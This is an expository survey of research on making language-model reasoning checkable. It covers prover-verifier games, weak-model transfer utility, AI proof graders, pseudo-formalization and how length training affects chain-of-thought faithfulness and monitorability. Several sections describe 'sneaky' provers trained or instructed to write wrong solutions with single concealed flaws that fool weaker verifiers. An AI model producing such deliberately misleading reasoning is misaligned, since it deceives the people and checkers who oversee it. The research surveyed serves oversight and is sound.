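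OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that training a model only for correct answers led it to write long solutions. People made nearly twice as many errors checking these solutions as they did checking less optimized ones. Their accuracy fell most on questions the model could not reliably solve, where an audit is most useful. After about 8,000 training steps, the solutions reached the maximum length and the model's own accuracy dropped sharply.

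Over successive rounds of the game, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, they judged these solutions as well as those of the initial model, which had learned from human-written derivations, although the trained prover solved many more problems.

The solutions in OpenAI's published example also became longer. In the problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The initial model wrote two lines, one for 3 × 3 = 9 and one for 5 × 9 = 45. After five rounds of training, the solution repeated each fact from the question before using it, so a reader can check each multiplication without going back to the question. This is only one example, but it shows that added text can help when it supplies something the reader would otherwise have to look up.

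### How much weaker the verifier should be

Training went much the same way with verifiers that had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's training compute. It failed at both extremes:

| Verifier's compute relative to the prover's | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable training, weak provers, poor legibility |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/60 | Provers become more accurate over the rounds |
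| Equal | Accurate provers, poor legibility, and a verifier that does not become harder to fool |

Kirchner and colleagues suggest that the smallest verifier may be unable to check the solutions. With that verifier, one solution to the problem about Shawna's father opened with a long passage introducing "useful notations" and "useful concepts", converted the ages into dollars and arrived at 385. When the verifier is as large as the prover, the sneaky prover may be able to predict the verifier's mistakes more easily. The researchers could not rule out that other training settings would have worked with either of these verifier sizes.

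Within the workable range, larger verifiers resisted attack better. The researchers trained new sneaky provers against each verifier, using three rewards. None of these provers beat a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute after the first round. A verifier with a thousandth of the compute remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until the fifth round.

### Wrong solutions written to deceive

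Early sneaky solutions often had several obvious mistakes, while later ones usually had a single flaw. In one later example, two flatmates share the cost of painting 1,150 square feet. A gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. They need 2.875 gallons, so they must buy three and pay $75 each. The sneaky solution adds up the areas correctly but gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25, an error that a reader will find by checking the division. It then rounds up to four gallons and charges each flatmate $100.

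A sneaky solution to the problem about Shawna's father has no arithmetic errors, but it calculates Shawna's age by multiplying Aliya's by 5 instead of 3, which makes Shawna 15 and her father 75. A reader has to compare each line with the question to find the mistake.

In a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed, ten contractors caught fewer sneaky solutions from later rounds. They had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice could have raised their accuracy in later rounds or fatigue could have lowered it. The study therefore cannot isolate the effect of the solutions. The main study left out the sneaky prover's solutions, so every wrong solution in it was an honest mistake, and it gives much better evidence about honest provers than about deceptive ones.

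The more recent *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* tested a verifier with no special training against a deceptive prover. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 had the right answers to graduate-level science questions but was instructed to defend wrong ones. The smaller Haiku 4.5 could question it for up to 12 rounds. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 6.1% of 198 runs. When Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and to keep up a convincing defence, the rate was 9.1%. Sonnet had not been trained against Haiku, and a prover trained that way might succeed more often.

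### The legibility tax

The prover-verifier game raised the prover's accuracy only half as much as training for correctness alone, a shortfall called the legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put the prover's accuracy at 60% after the game and 80% after training for correctness alone.

Kirchner and colleagues think this may overstate the tax, because their prover had to use the same text to find the answer and to justify it. A good justification leaves out the false starts that can help in finding an answer.

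Other training methods have improved the reasoning with little or no loss of accuracy. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured whether a model's reasoning is sufficient to determine an answer. They deleted the stated answer and asked a second model to answer twice, once from the reasoning alone and once from the reasoning and the question. The reasoning counted as sufficient if both answers agreed.

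Sufficiency fell on 17 of 40 tasks when a model with 3 billion parameters was rewarded only for correct answers. On a task about transforming matrices, the model became more accurate, but its reasoning shrank to a general plan with no intermediate results. In the grade-school experiment, the same kind of reward produced long, rambling solutions. Rewarding only correct answers can therefore make solutions less legible by adding text or removing steps.

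Yu and colleagues then added sufficiency to the reward. Sufficiency rose, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could raise its sufficiency score by copying the question into its reasoning, but the gains remained when the researchers deleted such passages. Training on a few worked examples first also helped. After 64 examples and further reinforcement learning, the model wrote out the matrix after each operation, so a reader could check the intermediate results.

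Sufficiency is a weaker requirement than the legibility an auditor needs. Reasoning that leads clearly to a wrong answer passes the test. Reasoning with missing steps can also pass, as long as the second model fills them in the same way each time.

### Leaving the explanation to a translator

Kirchner and colleagues had suggested letting one model solve the problem and training another to turn its working into a readable justification. This leaves the original reasoning unchanged, which matters because they worried that training the chain of thought itself for legibility might teach a model to hide its intentions.

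Kim and Lee's system first trains a solver only for correct answers, then freezes it. A translator receives the problem and the solver's working, and plays either a faithful or a sneaky role against a small verifier. It must keep the solver's answer in the faithful role and argue for a wrong answer in the sneaky one.

Completeness therefore requires only that the verifier accept the translation whenever its answer is right, whereas in the original game the prover has to be right about every problem. A system can then be checkable even if it gets some problems wrong. Kim and Lee prove that the equilibria of their game are exactly the cases in which the translator is faithful and completeness and soundness hold.

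Two measures enforce the translator's faithfulness to the solver. The translator's prompt contains the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it, and any translation with a different answer receives a reward of −2. If the solver's answer is wrong, a translation that scores above average also receives a negative reward, so the translator gains nothing by making a mistake especially convincing.

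Kim and Lee tested the system on 1,024 grade-school problems:

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of cases, so the system lost almost no accuracy. But copying an answer is easy, so a high score does not show that the translation follows the solver's reasoning. The translator could replace a faulty step with a valid one, as an AI can when it translates a written proof into Lean. The comparison with the ordinary game is also uneven, because the prover in that game had no separate place to work out its answer. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of that prover's low accuracy.

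The paper did not test the translations on people, but it reports that the faithful translator's output generally became shorter and more structured. Its published example shows a problem with this. The example asks for the total number of books a library lent if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today.

| Translation | Yesterday | Today | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful, before training | 42 | 3 × 42 = 126 | 42 + 126 = 168 | 168 |
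| Faithful, after eight rounds | 42 | 3 × 42 = 126 | missing | 168 |
| Sneaky, after eight rounds | 42 | 3 × 42 = 126 | missing | 126 |

Training removed a lot of padding from the faithful translation, but it also removed the addition step. The correct and deceptive texts now contain the same two steps and differ only in their answers. To tell them apart, the verifier has to notice that the question asks for both days and do the sum itself. That is easy here, but in a harder problem the missing step might be beyond a weak verifier.

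### Measuring how much a weaker model can use

Roytburg and colleagues measured legibility in models that nobody had trained for it. They collected 84,396 reasoning texts from 12 openly available models, on competition mathematics (the MATH dataset), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and law-school logic puzzles (LSAT). Their measure, transfer utility, shows how well a weaker model can finish a solution that a stronger one has begun:

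1. Take a text in which the stronger model reached the right answer.
2. Cut it off after every third sentence.
3. Give each fragment to a weak model and let it continue.
4. Record whether the weak model gets the right answer.

First-order transfer utility is the share of correct continuations, averaged over all cut-off points from the beginning of the text to the end. Suppose there are five cut-off points. If the weak model succeeds from the third one onwards, the text scores 60%. If it succeeds only with the full text, the score is 20%.

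This measure alone would favour a text that gives away the answer in its first line. A second-order measure therefore records how much the point at which the weak model first succeeds varies. It is low if the weak model nearly always first succeeds at the same stage, and high if the first successes are spread evenly from beginning to end.

Concise texts scored poorly on the first measure. Roytburg and colleagues argue that strong models trained for efficiency leave out steps that a weaker model needs but they don't. The table gives results for six of the models on competition mathematics. Its last two columns show how many flawed texts Phi-3-Mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, caught when it read them in full.

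| Model | Mean length (tokens) | First-order transfer utility | Catch rate, inserted errors | Catch rate, natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 581 | 34.7% | 77.2% | 34.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 593 | 39.1% | 76.0% | 71.5% |
| Magistral-Small | 684 | 34.2% | 70.4% | 53.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 1,311 | 52.8% | 75.5% | 84.5% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 2,164 | 60.0% | 87.7% | 73.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3,456 | 54.9% | 82.6% | 81.0% |

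GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma-3-12B wrote texts of almost the same length, but Phi-3-Mini caught twice as many of Gemma's natural errors, so length cannot explain the difference. GPT-OSS-120B solved 96% of these problems and Gemma 83%, and the stronger model's rare mistakes may be harder to spot. When another model inserted errors into correct texts on a shared set of problems, Phi-3-Mini caught them at nearly the same rate for both models.

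### Whether transfer utility is just length

Longer texts give a weak model more material at every cut-off point. Across all 36 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between length and first-order transfer utility was 0.685, where 1 would mean the rankings were identical and 0 would mean there was no relationship.

Roytburg and colleagues removed the part of transfer utility that length predicts and found that the remainder had a correlation of 0.729 with the original scores. They take this as evidence that the measure captures more than length, but the correlation would be about this high even if the remainder were pure noise. If two measurements have a correlation of r, removing one from the other with a straight-line fit always leaves a remainder that correlates with the original at √(1 − r²). Here r is 0.685, which gives 0.73. Within competition mathematics and science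 separately, the correlation fell to between 0.4 and 0.45, which is not statistically significant for 12 models.

More accurate models tended to have lower transfer utility (a correlation of −0.39), and controlling for length barely changed the correlation (−0.37). GPT-OSS-120B's low ranking therefore fits a pattern that length doesn't explain.

Some high scores depended on the answer appearing early. When the researchers excluded fragments that already contained the answer, Kimi-K2-Thinking fell from first place to sixth in mathematics and from second to ninth in science. OpenReasoning-32B, which wrote the longest texts on average, came first on all three datasets. GPT-OSS-120B came last in mathematics and science but eighth in logic.

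### How well it predicts checking

Roytburg and colleagues tested whether transfer utility predicts how well weak models check reasoning by asking them to read complete texts and answer only whether the reasoning was fully correct. Phi-3-Mini could solve just 21% of the mathematics problems on its own. As a checker, it averaged 86.5% across two rates, the share of inserted errors it caught and the share of correct texts it accepted. Guessing would average 50%. So a weak model can check much work that it could not have produced. In science its average was only 57%, probably because it lacked the factual knowledge.

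The next table shows how closely transfer utility tracked Phi-3-Mini's performance on inserted errors.

| Subject | Correlation with catch rate | Correlation with precision | Precision, after controlling for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.62 | +0.90 | +0.84 |
| Logic | −0.32 | +0.82 | +0.73 |
| Science | −0.36 | +0.77 | −0.09 |

High transfer utility was associated with more reliable flags in both mathematics and logic, but with more errors caught only in mathematics. A likely reason for the logic result is that weak checkers mistake skipped steps for errors, so including those steps reduces false alarms without making real errors easier to see. In science, the relationship disappeared once the researchers controlled for length.

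The results also varied with the checker. OLMo-3-7B, a somewhat larger model, gave a similar result for inserted errors in mathematics, but for natural errors, transfer utility hardly predicted its overall score. Llama-3.2-1B did worse than guessing on inserted errors in mathematics, so its correlations are little evidence about legibility.

All of this evidence is correlational, and Roytburg and colleagues caution that raising a model's transfer utility might not make its work easier to check. In *Beyond Correctness*, Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to increase its transfer utility. They cut each of its solutions at a random point between 30% and 90% of its length and gave the fragment to a model less than half the size. They rewarded the first model ten times as much when the smaller model continued the fragment correctly as when its own answer was correct.

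Accuracy rose slightly compared with training for correct answers alone, from 76.2% to 77.0% on competition mathematics and from 89.4% to 92.0% on grade-school problems, so there was no legibility tax. However, the researchers measured accuracy and consistency, not whether a checker found more errors. Their reward may not encourage a model to make its errors visible, because a fragment with a mistake in it still gets the full reward if the smaller model reaches the right answer. Roytburg and colleagues found that weak models do sometimes reach the right answer from a wrong text. They did so much less often than from a correct text, but more often when the wrong text came from a model with high transfer utility.

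## How well AI graders find errors in long and in terse proofs

The checkers in the prover-verifier experiments read solutions to single exam-style questions. Developers and mathematicians also use language models to grade olympiad solutions and research papers, which are longer and often leave out steps. A grader may lose track of a long proof, or it may fill in a step missing from a terse one and accept the incomplete proof.

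### Accuracy on longer proofs

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) tested 24 models on proofs in a small formal notation that a program can check. In one task, each line states a formula and the earlier formulas it is supposed to follow from. A correct line might derive "A15" from "A16 or A15" and "not A16". The model must decide whether the proof is correct and, if not, identify the first faulty line.

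This task has 300 proofs generated by automated provers, with a median length of about 72 lines. The researchers put errors into 53 of the proofs, for example by negating the conclusion of a line. They also added irrelevant premises to some lines as distractors.

The accuracy of the 12 best models barely changed with proof length, but the length curve covers only proofs of up to about 150 lines. It leaves out the only longer ones, 15 proofs about De Bruijn formulas (a family of test problems), because 15 were too few for a reliable estimate. These proofs, the longest of which has 825 lines, were also the main exception to the strong models' good results. This doesn't show that length lowers accuracy, because their lines also contain very large formulas.

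Among the other proofs, the kind of problem could matter far more than length. Mistral's Magistral model correctly graded 40% of the proofs based on pyramid-shaped graphs, which are the longest apart from the De Bruijn proofs, but only 3% of those based on a variant of the pigeonhole principle.

Overall accuracy also overstates how well the graders find errors. Since 247 of the 300 proofs are correct, a program that accepted everything would score 82%. Every strong model was less accurate on the 53 incorrect proofs than overall, and DeepSeek Reasoner's accuracy fell from 72% to 17%. Part of the gap comes from graders rejecting a proof but misidentifying where the error is. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected all 53 but found the right line in only 88% of them.

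A harder set contains 50 proofs of 720 to 987 lines, nine of them with a single error. An average proof in this set has more than 200 subproofs that each make a temporary assumption, and these are typically nested about five deep. The researchers tested only the four strongest models they had, three of which also took the first task:

| Model | All 300 proofs | The 53 incorrect ones | 50 long, nested proofs |
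|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 88% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93% | 75% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 64% | 64% |

Accepting every proof would again score 82%, and all four models scored lower than that even when they only had to give a verdict. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave about 24 wrong verdicts. Only nine proofs had errors, so at least 15 of those verdicts were false alarms.

As in the 100-step example, false alarms add up with length. A grader that wrongly objects to one correct line in a thousand will reject 57% of correct proofs with 839 lines, the average length in the harder set. Nesting may also have contributed, since the proofs in the first task are mostly flat.

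The same models judge single steps much better. Arkoudas and Batzoglou collected 928 faulty steps from proofs that nine leading models wrote, one from each flawed proof. In one step, GPT-5.2 derived "A15" from "A16 or A15" alone. When the researchers showed each model its own faulty steps in isolation, it recognised every one as wrong and rated most trivial. The test included no correct steps, so it doesn't measure false alarms, but it suggests that checking a proof in small pieces could help.

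### Pseudo-formalization

Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, apply this idea to proofs in ordinary language. A proof assistant can check modules separately because formal code states exactly what each one assumes and proves. Pseudo-formalization borrows that structure but keeps the prose, so it also works in areas of mathematics that nobody has formalized. The method has four steps:

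1. **Translation.** A language model rewrites the proof as modules. Each has premises, a conclusion and a proof, and names any other modules whose conclusions it uses. Modules may not depend on each other in a circle. They can inherit assumptions, so a lemma inside a section about whole numbers doesn't have to repeat that n is a whole number.
2. **Separate checking.** The model checks each module in a new call. It sees the module, its inherited assumptions, and the statements of the results it uses. It takes those results as proved, but must confirm that their conditions hold here.
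3. **Calibration.** Another call receives all the objections and decides which of them are real errors in the original proof. The user can set how strict this call should be.
4. **Repeated runs.** The whole process runs several times, and an error counts as found if any run reports it. More runs catch more errors but also add false alarms.

One of the paper's examples is an AI-written solution to a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The solution first shows that a set S cannot contain both a number d and −d. A later lemma uses this result as if it meant that all nonzero members of S have the same sign. That doesn't follow, since the set {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second. The separate check puts the early result next to the step that misuses it, and the grader reports the error.

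### More text in total, less at a time

Barkallah and colleagues prove that the text needed for one check doesn't have to grow with the proof. Suppose a proof has n modules. The premises, conclusion and proof of each are at most L characters long, and no module inherits assumptions through more than D levels. Then a language model of fixed size can check the proof in about n calls, each with a context of at most

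c × L × (L + D + 1)

where c depends on the checking procedure but not on n. The reason is that a module's proof, at L characters, has room to name at most L other modules, and the module inherits from at most D others. Each of these adds only a limited amount of text.

Suppose each module has 250 words, and each check needs another 250 words of assumptions and earlier results:

| Modules | Length of proof (words) | Words per check | Total words read |
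|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10,000 | 500 | 20,000 |
| 400 | 100,000 | 500 | 200,000 |

The modular check requires twice as much reading as a single pass through the proof, but each call covers at most 500 words. A grader that checks the whole proof at once must read 10,000 words in the first case and 100,000 in the second.

The theorem limits how much a check has to read but doesn't guarantee that the check will find an error. Barkallah and colleagues expect shorter contexts to help because language models often perform worse on long inputs. The theorem also assumes that someone has already divided the proof into small modules, which may be impossible if one step depends on hundreds of earlier ones. In the experiments, the module checks did not get longer as the proofs did, but the calls that translate the proof and calibrate the objections still read all of it.

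### Results on competition proofs and research papers

Barkallah and colleagues compared their method with a direct grader, which reads the whole proof in one call and lists the errors. For the first two benchmarks, both methods used the small model GPT-5.4 mini and up to eight runs.

Hard2Verify contains 200 AI-written proofs for 80 competition problems, with a label for each of 1,860 steps. After eight runs, pseudo-formalization and the method it was compared with had both caught around 90% of the flawed steps, but pseudo-formalization wrongly flagged 28% fewer correct steps per proof. Over whole proofs, pseudo-formalization caught considerably more of the flawed ones but wasn't consistently more precise.

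The researchers built ArxivMathGradingBench from mathematics papers whose authors later announced a correction to a particular lemma, theorem or proposition. The grader receives the uncorrected version and must locate the errors. The paper describes the benchmark as 100 papers with 109 known errors, although an appendix describes a final set of 35. Even after eight runs, both methods missed roughly 40% of the known errors and reported several others per paper that matched none of them. Pseudo-formalization caught more of the known errors than the other method and raised fewer unmatched objections.

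Some of the unmatched objections may be real errors that the authors never announced, so the graders' true precision could be higher. It could also be lower, because a report counts as a match if it points anywhere inside the right result, even if it gives the wrong reason. The advantage in catch rate was larger here than on Hard2Verify. Modules may help most with long texts, but research papers are also more difficult, which could explain the difference instead.

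A third, much smaller benchmark counts an error as caught only if the grader correctly identifies both where it is and why it is wrong. It has 16 AI-written proofs of research problems, in which expert referees found 24 errors. In a single run with the stronger model, GPT-5.5, pseudo-formalization caught 66% of the errors and direct grading caught 54%, with almost the same precision (77% and 76%). Further runs raised the catch rate of pseudo-formalization to 71% and hardly changed that of direct grading.

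These comparisons give both methods the same number of runs but not the same computing power. A direct grader makes one call per run. An average Hard2Verify proof has about ten modules, so pseudo-formalization needs at least 22 calls: one to translate the proof, ten to compare the modules with the original, ten to check them and one to calibrate the objections. The researchers gave the direct grader up to eight runs, but this did not close the gap because each extra run also added false alarms.

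### Which parts of the method help

Barkallah and colleagues also removed or replaced one part at a time on Hard2Verify:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Don't compare the modules with the original | Slightly worse, at about three quarters of the cost |
| Check the whole rewritten proof in one call | Worse than the full method, but better than direct grading |
| Accept every objection without calibration | Worse than direct grading |
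| Keep the original text and judge each step in its own call, with the full solution in view | Fewer false alarms, but many more missed errors |
| Do the same without showing the rest of the solution | Worse on both measures |

Stating the premises and conclusions therefore helps even if the grader still reads everything at once. Splitting up the work is not enough by itself. The version that judged each original step separately needed about 56 calls per solution to match the catch rate the direct grader reached in one. Ordinary proofs often leave out what a sentence depends on, so the grader has to work that out again in each call.

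Calibration is also an important part of the method's success. The calibrating call reads the whole proof, using the objections from the separate module checks as leads. The researchers told it to filter those objections, re-grade every original step and add any errors that the checks had missed.

### Errors that the translation adds or removes

As with translation into Lean, the translating model may silently repair a wrong step, or it may misstate a correct one and cause a false alarm.

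Barkallah and colleagues instruct the translating model to keep the original wording where possible and not to fix, strengthen or add anything. A second call looks for claims that became stronger or weaker, arguments that were added or dropped, and symbols that changed meaning. It must not judge whether the proof is correct. If it finds a discrepancy, the model translates the proof again, up to three times in total for a competition proof and five for a paper. If problems remain, the process continues with the imperfect translation.

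Calibration is a second safeguard, but it should work better against added errors than against repairs. The calibrating call can dismiss an objection to an added error by checking it against the original proof, but a repaired error produces no objection, so the call has to find it by rereading that proof. In the experiments, comparing the modules with the original had a small overall benefit, but the results don't show how often either kind of mistake gets through.

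Barkallah and colleagues suggest training models to write their proofs as modules, which would remove the need for translation. They think this would be a small burden compared with finding a correct proof.

### What graders do with skipped steps

When a terse proof leaves out a reason, a grader has to decide whether the reason is easy to supply or doesn't exist. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* They had two leading commercial models and four smaller open ones grade AI-written solutions to olympiad-level problems. Human experts had already marked the solutions.

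Naik and colleagues found that the smaller models missed errors 13.3 percentage points more often, on average, than the commercial ones, while the two groups' false-alarm rates differed by only 1.1 points. In one example, GPT-OSS-120B, one of the smaller models, made up the justification missing from an incomplete case analysis and accepted the proof. In another, it repeated a proof's faulty combination of inequalities and approved it. Both kinds of mistake appeared in all the models they examined.

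Stricter instructions lead graders to miss fewer errors but reject more correct proofs. With one strict prompt that asks for step-by-step grading, most models accepted almost no flawed proofs but rejected many more correct ones, and GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy (the average of its catch rate and the share of correct proofs it accepted) fell by 27.3%. Naik and colleagues suggest that a grader working step by step may overlook a later part of the proof that resolves an apparent problem. However, judging each step separately led to fewer false alarms in Barkallah and colleagues' experiment, so the prompt's strictness may be the more important cause.

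A grader can also reject many proofs without finding the actual errors, so Naik and colleagues took 140 flawed proofs and had a model describe the error in each, using a correct solution and the marking scheme. They counted an error as caught only if the grader's explanation matched that description. They then used an AI coding agent to search for better prompts. One of the 12 prompts it produced tells the grader to act as if it knew little mathematics and adds, "Do not fill in gaps yourself." Another tells the grader to assume that every proof is wrong until no step is in doubt.

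GPT-OSS-120B found the error in 137 of the 140 proofs with at least one of the 12 prompts. No single prompt came close to that, and with the strictest one the model found the error in 108, or 77%. The prompts differ in many ways, so the results don't isolate the effect of the instruction about gaps.

Used alone, these prompts had false-alarm rates of up to 37.3%. If 100 of 1,000 proofs were flawed, the prompt with the highest rate would reject about 336 of the 900 correct proofs. Even if it also caught all 100 flawed ones, fewer than a quarter of its rejections would be right.

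One of the 12 prompts uses the graders' tendency to fill gaps. It instructs the grader to repair the proof, then reject the original if it needed specific changes. The grader can still supply the missing argument, but has to report that it did so.

To reduce false alarms, Naik and colleagues combined the verdicts of 12 calls. Five calls used the same general prompt, and the other seven each checked for a different kind of problem. A proof passed if at least eight calls accepted it. This method missed fewer errors and raised fewer false alarms than the best ordinary prompt. On one of the three sets of proofs, the balanced accuracy of Qwen3.5-35B, another of the smaller models, rose from 75.5% to 85.2%. The share of proofs on which it gave the same verdict three times in a row rose from 76.8% to 92.0%.

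Graders can also be inconsistent about skipped steps within a single task. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that GPT-5 rejected several formal proofs because a line removed a double negation without the separate step that the rules required. In another proof, it accepted a line with the same omission.

### Deciding which omissions are acceptable

Without a rule about omissions, two graders can understand a proof equally well and still disagree about it. Barkallah and colleagues have the module checker sort each problem into one of three categories. The examples below are illustrations:

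| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine gap | The missing step needs a substantial new argument | "The other cases are similar", when one of them isn't |
| Acceptable omission | The step is correct and either obvious to an expert or routine | "n² is even, so n is even" |
| Local repair | The reason given is wrong, but a small change fixes it | A citation of the wrong lemma |

For the research proofs, the grader's instructions are almost the opposite of the ban on filling gaps. The grader must first try to fill a gap itself. It should report an error only if the proof depends on a false claim, or if the repair changes the theorem or needs a new idea, a nontrivial result or a missing definition. For cited theorems, however, the grader must report an error if it cannot confirm that every condition holds. These rules let a short proof omit routine work but not rely on a theorem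 that doesn't apply.

Human graders need similar rules. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had 13 people with olympiad experience judge 5,062 AI-written proofs as correct or incorrect. To prevent overly strict grading, the guidelines defined which omissions and how many mistakes a correct proof could contain. Four experienced judges first tested the guidelines on about 300 proofs, and the researchers then clarified borderline cases.

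Two judges independently graded about 10% of the corpus and agreed on 90.4% of those proofs. If the judges err independently, each with probability p, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so 0.904 = (1 − p)² + p² and p is about 5%. Most disagreements arose because one judge overlooked an error, so clearer rules about omissions could not have prevented them.

On a test set of 292 proofs, GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict 89.3% of the time, and taking the majority verdict of five attempts raised this to 90.8%. Two people agreed with each other about as often. Rejecting every proof would have scored 64%. Three of the four models that judged both their own and other models' proofs were least accurate on their own. This may be because a model that skips a step it treats as obvious when writing a proof also treats that step as obvious when checking.

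The human judges could also abstain if they found a proof too complex or convoluted. The corpus may therefore contain too few of the proofs that are hardest to audit, and the agreement figures may be too high for such proofs. After several hundred proofs, the researchers gave the judges AI-written summaries that pointed out possible gaps without giving a verdict. The judges reported that the summaries made them faster and better at finding errors. Their rate of agreement with the model that wrote the summaries did not change significantly, so there was no sign that they had adopted its opinions.

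## What training for shorter reasoning does to the written reasoning

A proof grader only has to decide whether an argument is correct, but an overseer reading a model's chain of thought may also want to know why the model gave its answer, for example whether it followed a hint or told the user what they wanted to hear. Length penalties during training can remove needless repetition from the chain of thought, but also sentences that would have shown the overseer why the model answered as it did.

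### Three ways to reward brevity

*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares three methods of training a model to write a shorter chain of thought (CoT). In all three, the model writes several responses to a mathematics problem, and reinforcement learning makes responses with higher rewards more likely. Let c be 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if wrong, and let n be the response's length in tokens.

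1. Fixed budget. Training cuts every response off after L tokens. The reward is c for the text that remains, so a response that has not reached its answer by then earns 0.
2. Target in the prompt. The prompt tells the model to think for b tokens, and b varies from problem to problem. The reward is c − α × |b − n|, where α sets the strength of the penalty.
3. Comparison with other samples. Let λ = 0.5 − (n − shortest) / (longest − shortest), where "shortest" and "longest" are the lengths of the shortest and longest responses to the same problem. A correct response earns 1 + β × λ. A wrong one earns β × λ if λ is negative and 0 otherwise, so a wrong answer never gains from being short.

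Suppose a model writes four responses to one problem, with L = 4,000, b = 3,000, α = 0.0001 and β = 1:

| Length (tokens) | Answer | Fixed budget | Target in the prompt | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Wrong | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2,000 | Correct | 1 | 0.9 | 1.25 |
| 3,000 | Correct | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5,000 | Correct | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Under the fixed budget, the correct responses of 2,000 and 3,000 tokens earn the same reward, so the model gains nothing by shortening responses that already fit the budget. The target also penalises responses for being too short, and it lets a user choose a length after training. The comparison favours the shortest correct response in every group, even if all of them are already short. None of the formulas depends on what the model leaves out, so the model can earn the same reward by cutting repetition, skipping steps or using a stronger idea.

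### Measuring faithfulness and monitorability

Faithfulness is how well the written reasoning reflects what determines the model's answers. Nobody can observe that directly, so Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured how much the reasoning helps another AI model predict the first model's behaviour. The predictor sees a question and the first model's answer, then predicts how the first model will answer a similar question, once without the original reasoning and once with it.

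The score is the gain in accuracy divided by the largest possible gain. For Qwen3-8B before length training, the predictors were right 68.30% of the time without the reasoning and 77.76% with it. The score is therefore (77.76 − 68.30) / (100 − 68.30), or 29.8%.

No predictor can reach 100% accuracy if the model gives different answers to the same question. If it answers A 60% of the time, a predictor that always guesses A is right 60% of the time, and no explanation can improve on that. The researchers sampled ten answers to each question to find this limit.

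Monitorability is how well an outside reader can detect a property of the model's behaviour. The researchers added a cue to a question, such as a colleague's opinion, and asked a monitor whether the cue had influenced the answer. The monitor was another AI model that saw only the reasoning. Suppose the monitored model gives the cued answer 20% of the time without the cue and 50% of the time with it. The cue then accounts for at least 30 of every 50 cued answers, or 60%. A monitor that flags 45% of the cued answers gets 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75 for detection. The researchers multiply this by the monitor's average success at avoiding false alarms. If that is 0.9, the final score is 0.68. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0. Because nobody knows which individual answers the cue caused, the detection figure compares only rates, so a monitor could get credit for flagging the wrong answers.

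### Less consistent answers

Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained three openly available reasoning models on 2,223 competition mathematics problems. They tested the prompted target at 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, which makes five settings per model and 15 in all. The faithfulness tests used seven non-mathematical datasets. In six, the model predicted something about a person, such as whether a patient has diabetes. In the seventh, it decided which group of people a self-driving car should spare.

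| Setting | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before length training | 32.7% | 29.8% | 38.4% |
| Fixed budget | 29.0% | 29.6% | 38.5% |
| Comparison | 23.0% | 33.1% | 29.7% |
| Target of 512 tokens | 24.6% | 30.6% | 21.5% |
| Target of 1,000 tokens | 24.3% | 26.4% | 21.3% |
| Target of 3,000 tokens | 26.4% | 25.3% | 20.3% |

Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings, but shorter text was not the main reason. Training by comparison cut Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65%, to around 350 tokens, yet its faithfulness rose. Olmo3-7B, trained with the 3,000-token target, wrote nearly three times as much as Qwen3-8B, but its faithfulness score almost halved.

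Most of the loss in faithfulness came from models answering less consistently. Across the 15 settings, the change in faithfulness correlated at 0.87 with the change in consistency, but only at 0.46 with the change in length. Under the 3,000-token target, Olmo3-7B's ceiling fell from 73.0% to 47.1%. If its reasoning had stayed equally useful relative to the ceiling, its faithfulness score would have dropped from 38.4% to about 25%. It dropped to 20.3%, so the lower ceiling explains about three quarters of the loss. By the same calculation, the ceiling explains more than half of the loss in eight of the 11 settings.

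The diabetes task had the largest losses. Before training, Olmo3-7B answered "yes" for every patient with diabetic glucose levels and "no" for 99% of the others, and it named glucose as the deciding factor in its reasoning. After training with the 1,000-token target, it answered "yes" in 91% of samples for diabetic patients, about half for prediabetic patients and a quarter for those with normal glucose. Its faithfulness fell from 76.7% to 11.8%. The model still presented prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor in its reasoning, but its answers no longer followed that reasoning reliably. An overseer would have to ask the same question several times to discover this, because reading one response more carefully would not reveal it.

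On other tasks, training made answers more consistent and faithfulness rose. On a bank marketing task, Qwen3-4B's consistency rose from 74.7% to 83–85% with the prompted targets, and its faithfulness score rose by around 20 points.

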